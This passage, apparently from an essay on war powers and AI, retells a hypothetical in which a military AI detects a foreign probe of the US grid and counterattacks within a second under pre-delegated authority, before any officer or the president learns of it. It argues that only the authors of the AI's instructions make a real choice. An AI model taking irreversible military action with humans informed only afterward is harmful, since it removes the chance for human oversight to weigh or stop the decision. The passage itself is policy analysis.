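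Some AI attacks may be too fast for any human to decide how to respond. In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign military AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. An American military AI system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and decides to counterattack in less than a second, under authority people had already delegated to it. Three minutes later it has disabled the attacker's air defences. An officer hears about it at 3:51 and the president at 7:30.

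In a case like this, the president and Congress are both too slow. Hamilton's argument for giving power to one quick decision-maker would favour the machine over both. Only the people who wrote the machine's instructions made a real choice, and they made it well before the attack, when Congress would have had time to debate the instructions and vote on them.
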